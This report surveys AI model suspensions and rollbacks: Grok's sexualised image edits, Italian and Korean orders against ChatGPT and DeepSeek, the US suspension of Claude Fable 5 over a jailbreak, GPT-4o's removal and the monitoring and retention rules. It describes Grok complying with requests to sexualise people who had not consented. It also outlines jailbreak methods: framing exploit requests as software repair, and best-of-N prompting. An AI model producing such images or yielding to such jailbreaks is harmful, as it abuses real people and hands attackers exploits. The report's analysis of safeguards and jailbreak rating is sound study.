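Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and one another, asking for sexualised or humiliating versions and often adding that the subject had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between, and with so few requests the drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly identical requests and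 refused them all. xAI answered Reuters' questions with a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

AI Forensics reported that Grok's website and app would produce full nudity, which Reuters did not ask for, as well as sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding sexualised images of people who appeared to be minors.

The British regulator Ofcom says that xAI responded in January by blocking pictures of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service too. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the curbs had not reached the app or website. xAI may have added the block later that month or only in some countries, or the block may have been easy to get around.

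### Blocks, regulators and app stores

Several governments acted before X's second round of restrictions. France had flagged the images as illegal by 2 January, and Britain, India and Malaysia opened investigations. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and that US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores.

This pressure built up within about two weeks, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which part of it led xAI to change course. Removal from the app stores was potentially the largest threat, since it would have cut off new phone users in many countries at once. The national blocks were more clearly linked to the company's later behaviour, because Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after X announced its new restrictions.

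National law also shaped the restrictions. X blocked the generation of images of real people in revealing clothing only "where it's illegal", so a person's protection depended partly on where the user making the picture lived. After further talks with Ofcom, xAI stopped its companion chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with users in the UK.

The formal investigations have moved much more slowly:

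- **United Kingdom:** In October 2026, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. It could not investigate how the standalone service made images, because of gaps in the law.
- **European Union:** The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 and had not decided it by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as "low risk".
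- **United States:** Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California ordered it on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on 23 November, accusing SpaceX of misleading consumers about Grok's safety while promoting Spicy Mode (The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*).
- **Other countries:** Authorities in Spain, Ireland and France were also investigating in November, according to The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures*.

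More than a dozen individuals have also sued. A federal judge in California refused to pause one proposed class action or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another alleges that xAI reused abusive outputs as training data (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*), but no court has yet established this.

The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York, saying Grok had made explicit images of her. xAI then sued her, arguing that its terms of service barred her from bringing the case there. *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Texas judge let xAI's suit proceed on 20 October. In Britain, where the MP Jess Asato is suing, SpaceX argues that an obviously fictitious image cannot breach anyone's privacy.

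### Why xAI corrected the text faster

In May and July, xAI could return Grok to its earlier behaviour by deleting an instruction. The image editor was harder to fix because it was doing what users asked, so there was no faulty instruction to delete. A precise repair had to recognise real people and revealing clothing in millions of pictures, and users could easily get around a narrow rule, as the leotards show. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

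The technical explanation accounts for the slow repair but not for why xAI left the feature on. To stop the harm, xAI could have switched off image editing while it worked on a precise repair, just as it had paused the account's replies in July and Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people. The refusals by xAI's competitors also show that better safeguards were feasible.

xAI had commercial reasons to keep it running. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, and the first restriction came with an invitation to subscribe. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. The antisemitic posts, by contrast, were an embarrassment days before xAI launched its next model, Grok 4. This evidence is circumstantial. The head of product did not mention the images,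 other news may have drawn people to X, and requiring payment details also makes abusers easier to trace.

Musk's dislike of "woke" chatbots helps explain why Grok had an instruction to be politically incorrect, and a taste for provocation may have made Spicy Mode attractive. Ideology is a poorer explanation for why xAI reversed some behaviours faster than others, because the company silenced Grok quickly in July even though the offending instructions reflected Musk's own views about political correctness.

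The company's view of who was responsible fits the timing better. In May, nobody had asked Grok about South Africa, so xAI could hardly blame users. In July, Musk partly blamed users when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts", but he still treated that as a fault in Grok. In January, X first responded by threatening users who prompted Grok for illegal pictures, comparing them to people who uploaded such pictures. SpaceX is now suing at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

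## Government orders to suspend a model or service

Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok without xAI's help. A government can also order a company to cut off its users, as Italy's Garante did with Replika. The company must then decide how to comply, and it may switch off far more than the order covers.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order that OpenAI immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Eleven days earlier, a software bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT could state falsehoods about real people.

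A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy. New and existing users lost access unless they used a VPN. OpenAI paused renewals and refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, kept working.

In April, the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, find a proper legal basis for training on it, and ask users their age. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after 28 days. It had added an age question and an objection form, but said it did not yet have the technical means to correct false statements, so it offered to erase them instead. OpenAI could meet most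 of the conditions with notices and forms, which helps explain why ChatGPT came back much sooner than Gemini's feature for generating pictures of people.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app became hugely popular in January 2025. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what data the app collected and where it stored them. On 29 January, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The two companies behind the app told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and on 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

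The order against DeepSeek was about as broad as the one against OpenAI, but it had less effect. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, at least at first, because removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones. OpenAI had also carried out its order itself, while DeepSeek disputed that the regulator had authority over it.

In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the country's privacy commission, suspending new downloads on its recommendation on 15 February 2025 and acknowledging that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Existing users could still open the app and the website, though the commission advised them not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so neither country's action affected copies on other companies' servers.

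### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-known government suspension concerned a model's abilities rather than its users' data. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting faults in software. It gave a preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. On 9 June, it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive work.

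Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the company received the order. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, recorded when the model went offline, using a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. Times are US Eastern.

| Date (2026) | Event |
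| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering Willison through the API |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
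| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic cut off Willison's API access about 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving the order, and nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported the call and said the government cited a "national security threat" without giving details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

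The usual measure of response time, which starts at the first public report of a problem, is of little use here because Amazon had reported the jailbreak privately. Most users first heard of it when they lost access to the model.

### Why everyone lost access

The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It did not mention American users. The definition of a foreign person covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the country, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over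 AI Models*.

OpenAI had complied in Italy by blocking connections from Italian internet addresses. An address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. A block on foreign addresses would have missed a French student in Chicago and cut off an American on holiday in Paris. The nationality of business users was even harder to determine, because Anthropic may see only their company's account.

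The order took effect at once, and checking passports or other documents would have taken time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Willison's test ended with an error message containing an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

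The partial restoration on 26 June shows that the nationality rule was awkward even for known customers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but it also had to exempt the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Commerce could approve its few users by name.

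The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although a Fable user never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the opposite view of cloud software.

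Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might respond by citing *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Foreign users could extract some of Fable's abilities that way. The essay finds this argument unconvincing, since export rules do not treat ordinary software as a release of its source code just because an expert could reconstruct the code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the suit's practical purpose.

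### What the government feared

Fable and Mythos ran on the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The technique, broadly, was to present the task as ordinary software repair.

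David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly". He wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

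Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". The two accounts are compatible if Amodei refused to pull a model over a finding that officials had not documented. But Anthropic knew about the jailbreak itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had promptly notified the company, and Anthropic said in its statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

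Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Two sources familiar with the company told Fortune that Jassy's call with the White House was about something else and that he happened to mention the vulnerability. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) carries a Reuters report that he was among several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. Amazon also sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it stood to lose sales from a suspension.

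Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. The order came one day after the call, which left little time for a new evaluation. But government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch, so officials may have used those earlier results. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

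A rule about nationality is an odd way to address a jailbreak, since the technique works just as well for Americans. Fortune (2026) cites reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, which would better explain the rule. Alternatively, Commerce may have used the quickest power it had. Sacks's statement supports this second explanation, because he made lifting the controls conditional on a fix and did not mention foreign users.

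### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the Mythos jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The company tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

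If those results are right, suspending Fable 5 did not keep the reported outputs from anyone, because an attacker could have gotten them from another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. They do not show what the same technique could have produced on harder targets, where Mythos's advantage would matter. That possibility worried the government more.

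Anthropic's own rules make the failure look a little worse than the company's description of it as a minor case involving "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Its later list of what Fable's classifiers should stop includes exploit development as high-risk, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The 12 June statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. The output may have been harmless because weaker models could match it, but by this list the safeguards should still have caught it.

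Outside opinion was divided. According to Fortune (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the US government, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She called the technique extremely simple. That fits Anthropic's view that Fable was doing everyday work, but it also means an attacker would have needed no special skill to use the technique.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, considered the severity unresolved. It also cited Fable's own safety document, which reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the British result suggests that Fable's safeguards had weaknesses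 beyond the one Amazon reported.

Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is notable support for the company, because CAISI is part of the department that had ordered the suspension. But Anthropic itself reported the finding, in a post announcing the end of a dispute that both sides wanted to close.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

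Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the reported technique and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The figure measures Fable's resistance to only one technique, and an attacker can try that technique repeatedly. If 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic answers that the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can spot repeated attempts, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. Before the suspension, Microsoft had removed Fable from an internal tool because this retention period broke Microsoft's own rules.

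The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but did not publish a false alarm rate, so customers could not weigh the false alarms against the 99% figure. Fable had already launched with an unusually wide *safety margin*, meaning that the classifier blocks probably harmless requests in case some are dangerous. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, users complained of tighter limits on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to improve the classifier's accuracy.

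Fable was unavailable for 19 days. It returned first on Anthropic's own services, and soon afterwards on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and prompt reports of significant jailbreaks. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, on 26 June, to a small group of partners at the government's request. A wider release followed in July.

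### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the Amazon case, based on the public accounts.

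| Criterion | Question | The reported jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nowhere, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | More than one vulnerability, but only one demonstrated exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns it into a working attack? | Simple prompting, though a demonstration is not yet an attack |
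| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Hard while Amazon kept it private, easy once the press had described it |

If the first criterion, capability gain, is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, the lowest rating, however easy it is to find and use. On Anthropic's evidence, the case that took Fable offline would therefore get level 0. If an assessor found even a small gain, the other three criteria would also count, and the technique's simplicity would raise the rating. Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it.

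Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe fault in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the fault then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it also means that a developer's jailbreaks are rated less serious whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

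In June, the company under investigation made the comparison itself. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the government's response to the result. CNAS's criteria are similar to Anthropic's, but they also include depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a long conversation or an extended task. They also have no rule that a zero on one criterion decides the result.

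The industry has not yet adopted a finished standard. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely match Anthropic's. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the new one.

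The Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3 and again gives capability gain the most weight. It cautions that a jailbreak scored at zero can still be harmful and should be handled through ordinary security procedures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Even a final version would not bind the Commerce Department, which could still order a suspension over a jailbreak that the industry rates at zero.

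## When users force a company to undo its own restrictions

In most of the earlier cases, critics wanted tighter limits, but users can also press a company into giving up a precaution it chose for itself. Luka restored erotic role-play for older Replika accounts under such pressure. Researchers pressed Anthropic into changing one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards two days before the US government ordered the company to suspend the model.

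### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers within days. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, which may refer to the announcement rather than to when subscribers regained access.

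OpenAI had presented the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as an upgrade rather than a safety measure, but it also had a safety benefit. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic in OpenAI's own tests, and the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among its improvements. Restoring GPT-4o gave subscribers a model that OpenAI considered worse in both respects.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Neither reason addresses the concern about reliance. But OpenAI did restrict the restored model. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

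### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o. Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

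Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people angrier. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief showed no clear difference. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used the language of rights. That group is very small, and some association was likely anyway because complaints about lost choice overlap in meaning with complaints about rights. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by leaving GPT-4o available for a while.

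For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Yiwen Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted them by topic and argument. About 40% of the posts with interpretable text gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count under two headings:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
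| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users minded the change. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

Researchers also disagree about how seriously a company should take such a protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in OpenAI's models, treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It cites a researcher who considered the attachment itself a safety problem, because a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, a loud protest is poor evidence that the model was good for the protesters. But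 a company could use this argument to dismiss almost any complaint, and the argument doesn't apply well to users who had built their work around GPT-4o.

### Why the second protest failed

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in the previous August, but this time OpenAI went ahead with it.

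OpenAI's two reasons were that newer models offered more warmth and a choice of personalities, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That percentage understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers and most people use ChatGPT free. Of the 800 million users implied by OpenAI's earlier mental health estimate, 0.1% would be 800,000 people, though the daily figure may be based on fewer users.

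The number of posts therefore did not decide the outcome. In August, OpenAI took the model away from people who were using it every day and gave them no time to adapt. By February, most had moved to newer models, and the rest had two weeks' notice. A company that restores an old model for a few months may find it much easier to remove the second time.

Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the API model that had tracked the version in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A user with some programming skill could therefore keep using GPT-4o, but not the version that had been in ChatGPT since the spring of 2025.

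### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic changed explicit safeguards in Fable 5. When the company released the model on 9 June 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which Fable openly passed to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic took a different approach to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, for example by designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers.

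Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original wording from Fable's system card. It named three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model answers it
- adding *steering vectors*, numbers that shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction
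- *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights

These methods were hard to apply without side effects. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced signs of apparent distress, but that the released version did not increase those signs.

The limits were "undisclosed" only in that users could not tell when they applied; Anthropic had described the policy in the 319-page card. The company estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the secrecy affected many more people, because anyone who got a poor answer about training a model had to wonder whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Researchers comparing Fable with other models would have had the same doubt about their results.

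*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports two separate objections from critics, one of which was to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its replies.

Critics also objected to the limits themselves, whether or not Anthropic announced them. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would use its best model for its own research while sabotaging other people's, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, thought concentrating these abilities would slow science.

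Anthropic argued that faster progress at other developers could produce equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, but admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The policy also protected Anthropic from competition, and the company's terms already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the motive may have been partly competitive but considers it legitimate, and regards only the concealment as a serious mistake.

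Anthropic kept the limits but stopped hiding them. By the afternoon of 10 June, about a day after the launch, it had told Fortune that it would make them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In its apps, Fable now passes a flagged request to an Opus model and notifies the user. In the API, it blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up another model to answer.

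The change addressed Willison's objection but not Howard's. It may also have made the limits easier to evade, since users who see a notice know that their request triggered the classifier and can try rewording it. Anthropic warned of more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, but a researcher whom Fable wrongly flags can at least see what has happened and try another tool.

### Who holds the data for 30 days

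Anthropic kept a second precaution for longer. At launch, it required all customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it store their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. The rule affected businesses with *zero data retention* agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their data. It did not affect ordinary users, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier that checks each prompt separately and then discards it may miss the pattern.

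Businesses objected that the stored data could include confidential material. Microsoft restricted Fable internally within a day of launch and had its lawyers study the rule, according to a report relayed by Reuters. Many regulated firms found retention difficult because they have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes this warning and reports that OpenAI was developing a way to look for suspicious patterns without retaining customers' data.

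Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It released an early version in November. In the meantime, it let eligible businesses use Fable with zero retention, mainly for internal work.

| | Original rule, June | Temporary exemption, September | New system, November |
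| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | 30 days, with Anthropic or a cloud provider | None | 30 days, in the customer's own cloud account |
| Immediate checks by classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated search of stored data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human review of flagged conversations | A small group at Anthropic | No stored conversations to review | The customer's own staff |

Under the new system, the customer holds the encryption keys. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If it finds signs of a sophisticated attack, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversations, and the customer decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the data behind it. The 30-day rule, with review by Anthropic, remains the default for other customers.

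Most of the monitoring therefore survived, but Anthropic could no longer check an alert for itself. A bank whose password has been stolen wants to catch the thief, so this loss matters mainly when the customer is responsible for the misuse or ignores the alert. Separate storage may also make it harder to connect parts of an attack that uses several companies' accounts. The temporary exemption was a larger concession than the final system, because it removed the search across stored requests altogether. Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

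### What a company stands to lose

A restriction can cost a company the revenue from the blocked uses, and more if customers leave altogether. Anthropic expected Fable's hidden limits to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even if all of those had left, and each had spent ten times the average, Anthropic would have lost less than 1% of its revenue from organisations. It probably feared a wider loss of trust more than losing those customers.

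Data retention was a bigger commercial threat. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about the new system, including some of the largest US banks. OpenAI already offered zero retention to eligible businesses, so a bank that could not accept Anthropic's rule could use OpenAI instead. Customers would have had less power to make Anthropic change the rule if every leading developer had required retention. Just over a week before Fable's launch, Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public. That gave it another reason to avoid losing large customers, though it hasn't cited this as a motive.

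The GPT-4o protesters seemed less ready to leave. Only 2.3% of the interpretable posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives, and Lai found few stories of people switching to another service. Lai suggests that they felt unable to take their companion elsewhere, so they stayed and complained. But people who had already switched would have had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o, so these samples probably undercount them.

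None of the accounts of these reversals compares usage or revenue before and after a suspension in a way that shows a lasting loss. Wu cites revenue estimates for GPT-4o, but they come from its launch, when ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% in a day, and don't measure how many subscribers cancelled when it was removed. Anthropic completed what Business Standard calls the largest initial public offering in history about five months after Fable's 19-day suspension. Investors evidently still valued the company highly, but the share sale doesn't show whether particular customers left or spent less. Companies may therefore be giving up precautions to avoid losses that would have been small or brief.

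Disruption to customers' work is better documented, and a company can reduce it without abandoning a restriction. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a temporary option that lets organisations keep using an older model their work depends on while they adapt their custom chatbots and finish current projects.

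## What safety frameworks and laws require after release

Customers can persuade a company to drop a precaution only if nothing obliges the company to keep it. Such an obligation could come from the law or from the company's own *safety framework*, a published plan for handling its models' most dangerous abilities. Both deal mostly with the decision to release a model and much less with withdrawing one.

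### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic once promised to pull a model if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place at once, it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or handing certain subjects to a weaker model. If those weren't enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic expected to need this step rarely and set no deadline beyond acting "promptly".

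The promise is missing from version 3.4, published in July 2026 after a complete rewrite in February. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its public models and explains whether their benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide what to do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

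Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay, both about models that can automate AI research. If it has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider pausing". Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

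The company says it made the change because a developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. The newsletter thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But the old promise also had an exception, in a footnote to version 2.2, that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection.

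OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers released models in two sentences. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. A significant change to a released model, such as letting customers train it further, can also require a new assessment.

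Google DeepMind writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it "may" update its risk assessments and safeguards based on what it learns after release, including from incidents. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" reviews major changes to the safety argument. If a model has a dangerous ability that poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments, but it doesn't promise to take the model offline. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section on governance thin and noted how much the company still relies on its own judgement.

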